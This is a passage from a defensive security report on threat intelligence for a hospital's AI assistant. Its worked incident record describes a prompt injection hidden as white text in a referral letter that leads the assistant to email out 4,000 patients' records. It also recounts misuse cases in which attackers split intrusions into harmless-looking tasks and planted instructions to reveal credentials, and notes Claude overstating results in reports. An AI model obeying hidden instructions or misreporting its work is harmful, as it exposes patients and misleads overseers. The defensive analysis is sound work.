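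*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that MITRE draws its case studies from both real attacks and realistic exercises. The training company Practical DevSecOps notes that each case is labelled "incident" or "exercise". Researchers carried out some of the attacks, including attacks on OpenClaw, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems.

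In one real incident, ShadowRay, unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing permission check in Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. They stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Security scans left out the weakness because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. An operator relying on a list of recognised vulnerabilities would have missed it, but one that knew the technique could have looked for jobs that nobody had ordered. Colter and colleagues give an estimate of almost $1 billion for the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time, but they don't explain how it was calculated.

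Since October 2026 ATLAS has overlapped more with ATT&CK, its parent catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, which has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, including some new ones concerned with AI. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a report on a Japanese security news site, mentions prompt injection and the removal of data through AI agents among the additions. The same attack can therefore have a number in each catalogue, but the catalogues have few cross-references. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that ATLAS published explicit cross-references for only 33. The researchers had to infer the rest and could match them only at the level of tactics. Hospital staff who search by ATT&CK number may never see a record that has only an ATLAS number,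 so it is worth giving both where both exist.

Choosing the ATT&CK technique number for an attacker's behaviour takes judgement. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports that, when converting published reports into machine-readable form, matching each behaviour to a technique by hand was the hardest part of the work. The method was to choose the tactic first, then the most specific technique that the report supported, or the broader parent technique where evidence was limited. An operator writing up an attack on its own system can follow the same rule.

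ATLAS has rival vocabularies. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Its comparison table gives Cisco's framework full marks on all seven criteria and ATLAS full marks on one. The table lists ATLAS as not covering systems of several agents and tools, which was harsh even in December 2025, because MITRE had added techniques against agents in September. NIST's new draft taxonomy, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It helps people agree on terms, but ATLAS has better support in the tools that exchange threat intelligence. MITRE publishes ATLAS in STIX, and CIRCL, a Luxembourg incident response centre, hosts ATLAS techniques as ready-made labels for MISP, a widely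 used sharing platform.

### What the public databases contain

Before writing its own record, an operator might look for an earlier one to compare it with, but it will often find nothing useful. Contributors added 13 of the AI Vulnerability Database's 40 entries in 2022 and the other 27 in 2023. The ten visible reports date from 2022, 2023 and 2025. The database is still active, but it is a poor guide to current attacks. It also concentrates on weaknesses that arise during development and does not yet cover systems in use, which excludes most of what could happen to the hospital group's assistant.

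The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, and Krawczyk and colleagues rank it with ATLAS as the most mature and reliable of the sources they reviewed. That ranking is fair if the purpose is to learn what harm AI systems have done. Nearly every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date and the names of the system, the organisation that ran it and the people harmed. Fields that would help a defender, such as the attacker's intent and the way the system failed, are optional and often left empty, so an analyst can't reliably filter the incidents for attacks. Even a complete entry has no standard field for traces that a defender could search for in logs.

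Collections of malicious prompts vary more in quality than the other sources. Krawczyk and colleagues report ratings by HiddenLayer, in which size is a poor guide to quality. HackAPrompt has 602,000 samples in several languages, but it lacks labels, covers a narrow range of attacks and is on the "not recommended" list. A second collection, which repackages HackAPrompt and mislabels some of it, is also on the list. A third appears to be largely the work of one person. HiddenLayer recommends the Qualifire benchmark, which has 5,000 mostly English samples, and a collection of short injections in seven European languages, including German.

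Even a good collection of attacks may not cover the kinds an operator faces. Many of the attacks in Qualifire's collection are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model to break its rules through role play. A filter that catches those may still miss a polite administrative request at the bottom of a referral letter.

### A record of the attack on the hospital group

Suppose the hospital group's board has not yet decided whether a person must approve outgoing email. Late on Monday, 9 November 2026, somebody posing as a patient sends the assistant a message with a cardiologist's referral letter attached. The letter has a passage meant for the assistant below the signature, in white type on the white page. The passage is a fake request from the hospital's own records office to send the records of everyone waiting for a cardiology appointment, in batches, to an outside address, and not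 to mention this in the reply. By morning, when a mail administrator notices the traffic, the assistant has sent 40 emails, each with 100 patients' records.

The group's record for other operators could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Patient-messaging assistant on a rented model; can search patient records and email any address; nobody approves its emails |
| Time | First record search at 23:12 on 9 November 2026; last email at 01:50 on 10 November |
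| Delivery | Indirect, in a file attached to a message; the sender posed as a patient |
| Carrier | One-page referral letter from a cardiologist |
| Concealment | White text on a white background, below the signature |
| Context-break | The passage announces that the letter is over and an office task begins |
| Privilege escalation | Capability abuse: the assistant used permissions it already had |
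| Intent, in order | Find the records of a group of patients; send them outside; keep the reply silent about it |
| Effect | 40 emails containing 4,000 patients' records |
| Persistence | None found in the assistant's memory or settings |
| Return channel | Email to an outside mailbox |
| Techniques | ATLAS release 2026.05: prompt injection (AML.T0051); exfiltration through an agent's tools |
| Indicators | Sender's email address, recipient's domain, hash of the letter; discard after 30 days unless seen again |
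| Behaviour to look for | The assistant reads an outside attachment, opens records of patients other than the sender, then emails an address it has never used |
| Confidence | High that the letter caused the emails, because the log shows the first search seconds after the assistant read it; low about who sent it |

The delivery field was hard to fill in. The attacker was a user of the system, which fits McHugh's definition of direct delivery, but the instruction was in a document, which fits indirect delivery. The group chose "indirect" because a filter that checks only what users type would have missed the instruction, and added the detail about the false patient so that others could disagree with the choice.

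The record describes the hidden passage without quoting it. The exact text would help imitators, and many analysts now use AI models to summarise incoming reports, so a model might follow the instruction in the passage. The group can keep the original letter and give it to a recipient who needs it and knows how to handle it. The record also leaves out everything about individual patients, because other hospitals don't need those details to protect themselves.

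About half of the record is straightforward to convert to STIX. Each indicator becomes an object with a search pattern and the dates between which it is valid. Each technique becomes an "attack pattern" object that cites the ATLAS number, and a link records that the indicator points to the technique. MITRE's *ATLAS* repositories supply the technique objects, so the group needn't write them. Every object can have its own Traffic Light Protocol label, so the group could restrict the sender's address more tightly than the description of the technique. MITRE's scheme for sharing AI incidents also uses STIX, so the group wouldn't have to do the work twice.

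The other half has no obvious place in STIX 2.1. The standard has an incident object, but it holds little more than a name and a description, and there are no fields for concealment, context-breaks or ordered intents. McHugh plans an extension that would add them. For now the group has to put these entries into the description as ordinary text, where an analyst can read them but software can't sort by them. The behaviour to look for is also hard to record, because STIX has no standard way to represent a tool call by an AI assistant. The group can attach a rule for searching logs, written in another format, but each recipient will have to adapt it to the names its own system uses.

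Imagining the next attack is a good way to check the record. If the gang rewrites the letter as a laboratory report in Turkish and sends it from a new address to a new mailbox, none of the three indicators will match, but the recorded behaviour still will. If the gang gets the data out through a link in the assistant's reply instead of an email, only the last of the three steps changes, so a defender watching for the first two will still notice the attack.

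### False alarms

A recipient can use the record to build a detector, but attacks are so rare among ordinary prompts that even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a large operator's system handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, 20 of which are attacks, and its text filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. Each day the filter would raise 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 57 would be real. At five minutes per alert, staff would need about 85 hours a day to review them all.

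The same filter would look very accurate on a benchmark. Qualifire's 5,000 samples include 2,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless prompts, so the filter would raise 1,800 true alerts and three false ones. The results differ because attacks make up 40% of the benchmark but only 0.002% of the live system's input. Anyone buying a detector should therefore ask how many false alerts it raises per day on traffic like their own.

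A smaller operator gets fewer alerts, but the same proportion are false. If the hospital group's assistant handled 10,000 prompts a day and attacks were equally rare, the staff would see about ten false alerts a day and a true one every five or six days. They could check each day's alerts in under an hour, but after fifty false alerts in a row they might stop reading carefully.

A second condition can help a great deal. Suppose the large operator raises an alert only if the filter flags a prompt and the assistant then makes an unusual tool call, such as an email to an address it has never used. Suppose also that 80% of attacks lead to such a call, whether or not the filter catches them, and that 1% of harmless prompts do. The table shows the results under these invented but plausible rates, and the results if harmless prompts that the filter flags are much more likely than other harmless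 prompts to lead to unusual calls.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the text | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Unusual tool call | 16 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 4 |
| Both, if 1% of harmless flagged prompts lead to an unusual call | 14 | 10 | 59% | 6 |
| Both, if 20% of them do | 14 | 200 | 7% | 6 |

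Either condition alone is nearly useless as an alarm, but requiring both produces about 24 alerts a day, most of them real. The operator then misses about six attacks instead of two, though in most of the extra misses the assistant did nothing unusual and so probably did less harm. The operator can also keep the flagged prompts that raised no alert and search them later, when it learns from somebody else's warning what to look for.

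The last row of the table is the main reason for caution, because the second condition works well only if the two kinds of false alarm are largely independent, and in a hospital they may not be. A patient who writes "please ignore my last message and forward this letter to my new doctor" could set off the filter and also lead the assistant, quite properly, to email a new address. The group can find out how often this happens by collecting a few weeks of flagged prompts, having someone check which were harmless, and counting how many of those led to an unusual call. If the share is high, a more specific condition should work better. The group's record includes one, that the assistant first opened other patients' files, which a harmless request to forward a letter would rarely cause.

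Recipients of the record should repeat the count on their own traffic before relying on the rule. A hospital whose assistant can only email addresses already on file will see few unusual calls, while one whose patients often change doctors may see dozens every day.

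## Choosing and testing an outside intelligence service

After the attack of 9 November, the hospital group knows a great deal about the letter it received, but nothing about any that may have reached other hospitals. Outside services can provide some of this missing information. Some are free, while others cost several hundred thousand euros a year. A service can report only what its own sensors, customers and searches pick up, so an operator should find out what these sources are before comparing prices.

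### What the services can and cannot see

For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose employers paid for threat intelligence. Ten received indicators, ten received written reports and eight could ask the vendor's analysts questions. Operators of AI systems can now also look for more specialised services, such as searches for leaked model keys and scans of model-sharing sites.

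| Service | Data it rests on | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator feed | The vendor's sensors, its customers' networks and other people's feeds | A reworded prompt injection, or an attack from a new address |
| Analysts' reports | Investigations, customers' incidents and public posts | Attackers in countries or industries where the vendor has few customers |
| Search for leaked keys | Public code, websites and sometimes criminal markets | A key that a thief copied from a server and kept private |
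| Scanning of models and packages | Files in public registries | Private add-ons, code that waits until the test is over, and most behaviour hidden in a model's weights |
| Decoy AI servers | Whatever attackers do to the decoys | An attack built for one operator's assistant |
| Takedowns | Reports of a fake site, model or account, and the host's cooperation | Copies that nobody has reported |
| Analysts on call | The vendor's existing files and contacts | An attack that none of those contacts has noticed |

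An indicator feed is the easiest of these to connect, but it is poorly suited to the hospital group's top question, which is about instructions hidden in letters. A report or a conversation with an analyst would be more useful because either can describe a technique. Customers told Bouwman and colleagues that a contract typically allowed about ten questions a year, although vendors often didn't enforce the limit strictly. One customer had half of an analyst's working time. With ten questions, the hospital group could ask about each of its five priorities twice a year.

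A search for leaked keys fits the second priority. The hospital group can give the vendor a hash of the key instead of the key itself, and the vendor compares it with hashes of the keys it finds. Scanning packages and add-ons fits the third and fourth priorities.

Decoy servers record real attackers, but mostly those who scan the whole internet for open machines. An attacker won't send a cardiologist's letter to a decoy unless the vendor has made it look like a hospital. Decoys are more useful to an operator that hosts its own model. In a takedown, the vendor asks a hosting company, domain registrar or model-sharing site to remove something harmful. This may protect later victims, but it doesn't recover records that have already been taken. The hospital group's fifth priority is a break-in at the model provider, which the provider will probably know about before any vendor does.

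### What is available free of charge

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports about people who have misused their models. These reports draw on accounts and conversations on the providers' own systems, which no intelligence vendor can collect. Most of the cases concern attacks on targets other than the models, though. Each provider also decides which cases to publish, and it has little reason to reveal a weakness in its model before fixing it. The hospital group can learn about attackers' habits from these reports, but it should ask its provider directly about injections against assistants like its own.

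Security vendors also give away some of their research, and national cyber agencies publish alerts. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten kinds of free source performed in 54 confirmed attacks between 2010 and 2024. It also included 12 control cases, mostly serious vulnerabilities, for which no report of a damaging attack appeared within 180 days. A source that warns of the controls as often as the attacks does not help to tell which threats are real.

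| Free source | Attacks it reported, of 54 | Controls it reported, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Large security vendors' public research | 42 | 4 |
| Alerts from US-CERT, the US government's response team | 15 | 0 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 |

Vendors' public research and the US-CERT alerts together covered 50 of the 54 attacks. With one more source, which combined CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities with its joint advisories, they covered all 14 of the attacks on healthcare. One of those advisories warned that the ALPHV/BlackCat gang was targeting healthcare, 64 days before the gang attacked the American payments company Change Healthcare in February 2024.

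These results make the free sources look better than they are. Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if at least one public signal had appeared by the day it happened, so the study can't show how many attacks come without warning. Coverage also includes some reports published after the attack. The links between signals and attacks are also easier to see in hindsight. For example, the study counts a report on the emergence of the DarkSide gang as an early signal of its attack on Colonial Pipeline 270 days later, though no reader could have guessed the target. The study has no separate category for attacks on AI systems.

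Indicators sometimes appear on social media before they reach free feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a tool that collects indicators from social media posts. Over 31 days it found 1,126 that also appeared in six free feeds, and it found 18.7% of those before the feeds did. A team of four would do better to read a few good sources every day than to build such a tool. In the cases that Emeksiz and colleagues studied, half of the signals that came before or on the day of an attack came no more than 23 days ahead, so a team that reads only once a month could see them too late.

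### What independent tests of feeds have found

Much of the evidence on what buyers get still comes from two studies that predate AI-specific feeds. One of them, *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019), covers 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and eight lists of file hashes, collected mainly between December 2017 and July 2018. The lists came from free blacklists, a closed exchange run by Facebook and two paid services. Most entries appeared on only one list. The share was 73% for addresses reported for scanning the internet, 88% for those reported for guessing passwords and over 97% in the other four categories.

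A unique entry might be a valuable discovery or a mistake, so Li and colleagues looked for outside evidence. To check the scanning lists, they used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses where unexpected traffic probably comes from a scanner. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The scanning lists together contained 1.7% of them. Coverage rose to only about 10% for scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

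Some entries were plainly wrong. A paid list of malware addresses included one that belonged to Dropbox, and a free list included one of GitHub's. An operator that automatically blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from both services. Li and colleagues had also collected most of the same lists in 2016 and got much the same results.

The paid services in that study were cheap, at $1,000 to $10,000 a year. In 2020, Bouwman and colleagues gained access to the services of two market leaders by placing a team member as an intern with a customer. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups came from both, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the slower vendor was on average more than a month behind, although this figure is based on only 44 indicators. Almost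 none of the two vendors' indicators appeared in four large free feeds.

The overlap between two vendors' lists of indicators gives a rough idea of how much each vendor missed. In one comparison, 13% of the first vendor's indicators were also on the second vendor's list, and 1.3% of the second's were on the first's. If the two had searched independently for the same threats, the second vendor would have found about 13% of all the indicators, and the first about 1.3%. They probably watched different customers, which would make the true shares higher, but neither vendor looks close to complete.

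The low overlap suggests, if anything, that paid feeds add coverage, because two lists with almost nothing in common each hold a lot that the other lacks. Emeksiz and colleagues, who tested no paid feeds, cite it as a sign that such feeds add little coverage. Overlap doesn't show whether the extra entries would have helped the buyer.

In *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025), a partner organisation compared the feeds of two leading vendors with almost a year of logs from several government networks. About 248,000 indicators matched traffic within 50 days of their publication. For 81% of these, all the matching traffic came before the vendor published the indicator. With one vendor, activity peaked about 30 days before publication.

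Nobody checked whether each match was a real attack, and many probably weren't. But random false matches would be equally common before and after publication, so they would tend to make the feeds look more timely than they were. A late indicator can still reveal an old break-in if the operator has kept its logs long enough.

In the same study, one vendor published 224 million indicators over the period, but only 893 matched anything. Most of the indicators were file hashes, and network logs rarely show a file's contents now that so much traffic is encrypted. The hospital group should therefore ask how many of a feed's entries are of a kind that the group's own logs record, such as attachment hashes and the domains the assistant sends email to.

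Buying several feeds may not provide several independent opinions. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted harmless marked programs to 30 security vendors. When run, each program sent the researchers' server a coded description of the machine it was on, which let them follow the program from company to company. Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, reports that 67% of vendors ran and analysed such programs but only 17% shared what they extracted. Many vendors passed on other companies' findings, so five vendors that call a domain malicious may all be repeating a single company's finding. Galloway and colleagues also found that blocking could happen within an hour of submission or take up to ten days, depending on the vendor.

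Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, analysed 13,308 public threat reports from two decades and found that vendors favour particular regions and industries. Vendors' reports again overlapped little, but adding more sources brought diminishing returns. In the 2020 study, the two paid vendors wrote mostly about governments, armed forces and finance. A German hospital should ask a vendor how many of its reports last year concerned European healthcare, and how many of those involved an AI system.

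None of these studies tested a feed devoted to attacks on AI systems, so they can't show how well such a feed finds malicious models, dangerous add-ons or injected prompts. A specialised feed may well add more than a general one. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, reports that when a volunteer community listed malicious domains during the pandemic, existing defences already covered 58.4% of the whole list but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. This result is only a hint because it comes from another field, and a vendor that promises the same for AI should be able to produce an independent test.

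Prices are a poor guide to quality. In 2020 Bouwman and colleagues found that leading vendors charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year, while platforms that mainly collect material from other sources charged $30,000 to $100,000. One customer had negotiated a price down to a tenth of the original. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, reports in its *2025 State of Threat Intelligence* (2025) that 76% of large companies spend at least $250,000 a year, but this figure measures only spending. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that vendors sponsor much of the research on whether the spending pays off, and called for independent studies.

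Buyers interviewed by Bouwman and colleagues mostly relied on their analysts' impressions of a feed rather than measuring its performance. They preferred small, well-chosen feeds because these wasted less of their time. One head of security operations said that a paid feed had negative value because most of its alarms were false. Staff time matters, but a feed can also raise few alarms because it misses nearly every threat, so a trial has to measure both the staff time a feed takes and the threats it misses.

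### A 90-day trial

Before the trial, the hospital group should write down which of its five questions the service should answer, which free sources it already uses and what result would justify the price. The group will find it harder to judge that result honestly after a friendly vendor has spent three months answering its questions.

The hospital group can spend the first three weeks testing the service against past attacks. It picks ten, perhaps three of its own and seven public ones that involved something it uses, and asks the vendor for a year's archive before naming any of them. The archive must show when customers first received each item. The vendors in the 2025 study sometimes published an indicator a second time, so staff use the earliest date. For each attack, they note whether the service reported it, how long before or after the first trace of the attack, and whether the report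 contained enough to act on.

The replay should also include ten harmless events, such as a routine package update or a genuine referral from a new clinic. Like the controls that Emeksiz and colleagues used, these events show whether the service can tell an attack from normal activity.

Meanwhile, the live test starts on day one and runs for the full 90 days. The feed should raise alerts without blocking anything, because of what Li and colleagues found on some lists. Staff need to search for each new indicator in at least the previous 50 days of logs as well as in new ones, or the trial will miss the old activity that made up most of the matches on the government networks. They mix the matches with those from free feeds and hide the source, so that the people judging them don't know which came from the paid feed. Two people should judge each match separately, and they will sometimes disagree.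 The reviewers who built the collection of 54 attacks and 12 controls agreed on 84.5% of their checks before discussion.

A match counts as new only if neither a free source nor the hospital group's own alarms had found the same attack. Staff should also check where the vendor got the indicator, because a copy of a free one isn't worth paying for.

Some services produce too few matches for this method. To test a search for leaked keys, the hospital group can create a key that gives access to nothing, post it in a public code repository and time the alert. To test analysts on call, it can use the same method as a bank in the 2020 interviews, which asked four vendors about a group of attackers it had already investigated. One vendor knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right. After repeating the exercise a few times, the bank chose the two that had been right.

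### What the results would mean

Suppose the hospital group tries an indicator feed that costs €80,000 a year, or €20,000 for the quarter. All the results below are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real matches ÷ all matches | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Coverage | Replayed attacks that the feed had reported ÷ all replayed attacks | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Delay | Median time from the first trace of an attack to the feed's first report of it | 12 days |
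| New detections | Real matches that nobody else had supplied | 3 |
| Cost per new detection | Price for the quarter ÷ new detections | €20,000 ÷ 3 ≈ €6,700 |

The coverage figure is probably too high, because seven of the ten attacks were public and the vendor could easily have heard of them. The cost excludes staff time. Checking the 60 matches at 45 minutes each and €60 an hour would add €2,700, raising the cost per new detection to about €7,600.

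A bigger problem is that three attacks are a very small sample. If the feed finds an average of three new attacks a quarter, and they arrive independently of one another, then by chance alone it would find one or none in about one quarter out of five, and five or more almost as often. The hospital group has seen only one quarter, so it can't tell whether that quarter was a lucky one.

Given three new detections, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 a quarter, so each new detection could cost from about €2,300 to €32,000, excluding staff time. The precision estimate is more certain because it is based on 60 matches, but its interval is still about 11% to 32%. The interval for coverage, based on ten replayed attacks, is 12% to 74%. These ranges are too narrow if the matches are related, for instance if all three new detections came from one gang's campaign.

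Published studies have the same problem. None of the 12 control cases appeared in the US-CERT alerts, but Emeksiz and colleagues calculate that a source with that record could still report up to 22% of such cases in the long run.

More time would narrow the estimate only slowly. If the feed continued at the same rate for a year, the hospital group would have 12 new detections, and the estimated cost of each would range from roughly €3,800 to €12,900. Estimating the average to within about 20% would require nearly 100 detections, which would take eight years, and the attacks would have changed several times by then.

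A 90-day trial can therefore expose a bad feed more easily than it can rank two decent ones. If two equally good feeds find nine new attacks between them, one will find at least twice as many as the other about half the time. A rival that found six in the same quarter, against the first feed's three, might therefore be no better.

With so few new detections, the hospital group should ask what would have happened without each one. If one was a tampered package that the assistant had already loaded, €6,700 is cheap. If all three were clumsy break-in attempts that would have failed anyway, the feed has added very little protection. Written reports produce no matches to count, but the same test applies, and even a well-written report is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. A report that persuades the board to require approval of outgoing email may be worth more than the whole feed.

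### Terms to settle before signing

Licences for paid intelligence can forbid customers to pass it on, even when its Traffic Light Protocol label would allow sharing. In a 2020 study by Bouwman and colleagues, such terms kept the vendors' data on the customer's premises, and only the intern could work with it. A similar ban could stop the hospital group from warning the model provider about an attack on its assistant. The group should ask for written permission to give the provider, other hospitals, the national cyber agency and the police any indicator that has matched on its own systems. The contract should also let the group keep control of its own account of an attack, even if the vendor's information led to the discovery, and should state that nothing in it prevents a report required by law.

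A vendor can also learn from a customer's matches, the files it uploads and even its questions. If the hospital group asks whether anyone has seen letters that make assistants email out patient records, the analyst can guess that it has received one. The contract should state what the vendor collects, what it may use it for, whether it may tell other customers and whether it may train models on it. The safest course is to send as little as possible. When Galloway and colleagues submitted their marked programs, some spread to many companies the researchers couldn't identify, the quickest within minutes. A referral letter with a patient's name on it could spread in the same way.

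That makes deletion only a partial remedy. The vendor should promise to delete the hospital group's data, including copies held by subcontractors, by a fixed date after the contract ends and to confirm the deletion in writing, but it can't retrieve what it has already passed on. Some licences could also require a former customer to delete every indicator it received, so the hospital group should secure the right to keep those in its incident records and in the detection rules it built from them. Otherwise it may be unable to explain later why it shut down the assistant one night.

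The terms should require each indicator to come with its original source, date of first publication and expiry date, and require the vendor to tell customers promptly when it withdraws one. Customers can also ask who checks the work. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, surveyed 18 practitioners who produce and share threat intelligence, three of whom used large language models for it. The researchers then tested three recent models on the same work. The models were better than fixed rules at separating malicious traces from harmless ones, but they recovered only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence and had trouble supporting every claim. A vendor can reasonably use such models if an analyst reviews the output before the customer's systems act on it.

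The price may depend on how many people can log in, and a hospital with staff on night shifts may need accounts for more people than the four on its security team. A buyer can learn little about a service in one quarter, so a one-year contract with a right to leave after six months is a better deal than a discount for committing to three years.

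## Dividing the work between in-house staff and outside services

The hospital group needs its own staff for some threat intelligence work because much of the evidence of an attack exists only on its own systems. It also needs an outside service because its team of four can't watch an assistant day and night. A sensible division depends on who can see which evidence and what it costs to have someone available to respond to alarms at any hour.

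### What each party can see

After the attack of 9 November, the hospital group had nearly all the direct evidence: the letter, the log of records the assistant had opened and the 40 emails. Its staff also knew what normal use looked like. The assistant often emails outside doctors, so a stranger could mistake one of the 40 for a routine referral, but anyone who worked with the assistant would know it has no reason to send 100 patients' records at once.

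An intelligence vendor would have had none of this information, but it might have known that the same gang had robbed two other clinics, had registered the mailbox's domain a week earlier or was already offering patient records for sale.

The model provider would have had the text that passed through the model, including the hidden passage. It would not have had a full account of what happened next, because a language model doesn't send email itself. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the operator's software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The provider therefore has the request and the reported result, but the record of what was actually sent is on the hospital's mail server. The provider would have a fuller record if it ran the tool on its own servers, as some do with web search.

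AI model providers can connect attacks on different victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions that caused an AI vendor's automated testing environment to reveal its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. From the same infrastructure, the attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Each company could see only the attempts on its own systems, but Anthropic could see the campaign because the attacker was using its model, Claude, to run it. A provider would have much less to connect if the attackers did not use its model.

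A provider can also see a full conversation without recognizing its purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas on a network of dating apps, where Claude had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps advertised their service as fully human, but the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation.

Stolen keys are easiest to detect when the operator and the provider compare records. One activist whom Anthropic tracked ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the owners' own. An owner has no log of the thief's requests, while the provider has a record of every request but may not know which are genuine. If the hospital group's software logs 10,000 requests in a day and the provider's billing page shows 13,000 for the same key, somebody should find out who made the other 3,000. Automatic retries can explain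 a small gap, but a large one that lasts for days is a reason to call the provider.

### How Anthropic found a spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which the spies used Claude to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies misused a model rather than attacking one, but the case is still relevant to in-house capability because Anthropic's own staff found and investigated the campaign.

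The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked harmless. This let them begin attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Their persistent activity triggered Anthropic's monitoring in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second, faster than any person could type.

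Anthropic's threat intelligence team spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, using Claude to help analyse the data. The team banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The case is good evidence that a company with its own analysts and full records of its service can recognise a pattern that no single request reveals. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS, cites the detection as a reason for AI companies to share information with government. That conclusion is fair because Anthropic held records of the campaign that no agency had.

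The case is much weaker evidence that an ordinary operator should build such a team. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so its analysts get regular practice, while a hospital may face a serious attack on its assistant only once in several years. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't judge how quickly the monitoring worked. They also can't tell from one success how many campaigns the monitoring missed.

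Even Anthropic could see only what the spies did with Claude. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. Investigators therefore need the victim's own logs to confirm any break-in that a model reports in a transcript.

### Logs, and the least an operator must do itself

An operator that rents a model may have no prompts or answers to examine after an incident unless it saves them itself. Terms vary, but it can usually save the text it sends and the answer it receives, along with the model's version, a request number and the amount of text processed. The provider's website typically shows usage and cost for each API key. The provider may also keep a copy of prompts and answers for a limited time to look for abuse, but customers can't normally search it.

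| Question after an attack | Record that helps to answer it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | The full prompt, including attachments and retrieved records | The operator, if it saved them; the provider, for as long as the contract allows |
| What did the model try to do? | Its answers and its requests to use tools | The same |
| What did the tools do? | Logs of the mail server and the records system | The operator, unless the provider runs the tool |
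| Who used the access key? | Times and network addresses of requests | The provider; the operator may see only totals |
| Did the same thing happen to others? | Other customers' traffic | The provider |

Even a complete log may not show why the model followed the instructions in the letter. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the customer doesn't always receive it. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, because Anthropic wants to stop competitors from training their own models on it. So the hospital group may need the provider's help to find out why the model acted as it did.

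Some customers arrange for the provider to keep no prompts or answers, which is called zero data retention. A hospital has good reason to want this, since its prompts contain patients' records. But the provider then can't search earlier traffic when it learns of a new attack, and the hospital group's own logs would be the only record of its prompts and answers. In writing about sensitive biological research, Anthropic lists abuse of such arrangements among the ways that users connected to hostile states evaded its controls.

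Before an attack, the group should find out how long the provider keeps data and how quickly it can preserve a copy on request. The two sides should also agree who answers urgent calls at night and how that person will check that the caller is from the hospital. The contract should specify where the provider sends warnings, whether it shares any of the reasoning with investigators, and whether it will phone before suspending a key that patients depend on.

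At a minimum, an operator needs an owner for the assistant, retained logs, someone who can judge an alert, and a working way to contact the provider. The owner should be a named person who has a deputy and can switch off the assistant or its email without asking permission. The owner can also start any report that the law requires.

Logs should go back far enough to cover attacks discovered late, because thieves have used stolen keys for up to a month and vendors' indicators often arrive late. The hospital group could reasonably start with ninety days of full text and a year of bare tool records, without patients' details.

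Judging an alert depends more on knowing the assistant than on knowing about hackers. One way to test whether someone has this knowledge is to give them ten of the assistant's past emails, two of them altered to look like theft, and see whether they find those two. Operators also need to test whether they can reach the provider, preferably by calling late on a Sunday.

### What it costs to watch at all hours

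Someone on a 40-hour contract who is away for about nine weeks a year, counting holidays, sickness and training, works an average of about 33 hours a week. Covering one post around the clock, or 168 hours a week, therefore takes about five people.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median wage of $129,180 in May 2025. Five analysts at that wage cost $645,900 a year, before benefits, recruitment and any extra pay for nights. The lowest-paid tenth earn less than $75,090, and five at that wage would still cost $375,450. German wages will differ, but a German hospital also needs about five analysts, or slightly more if they have longer holidays.

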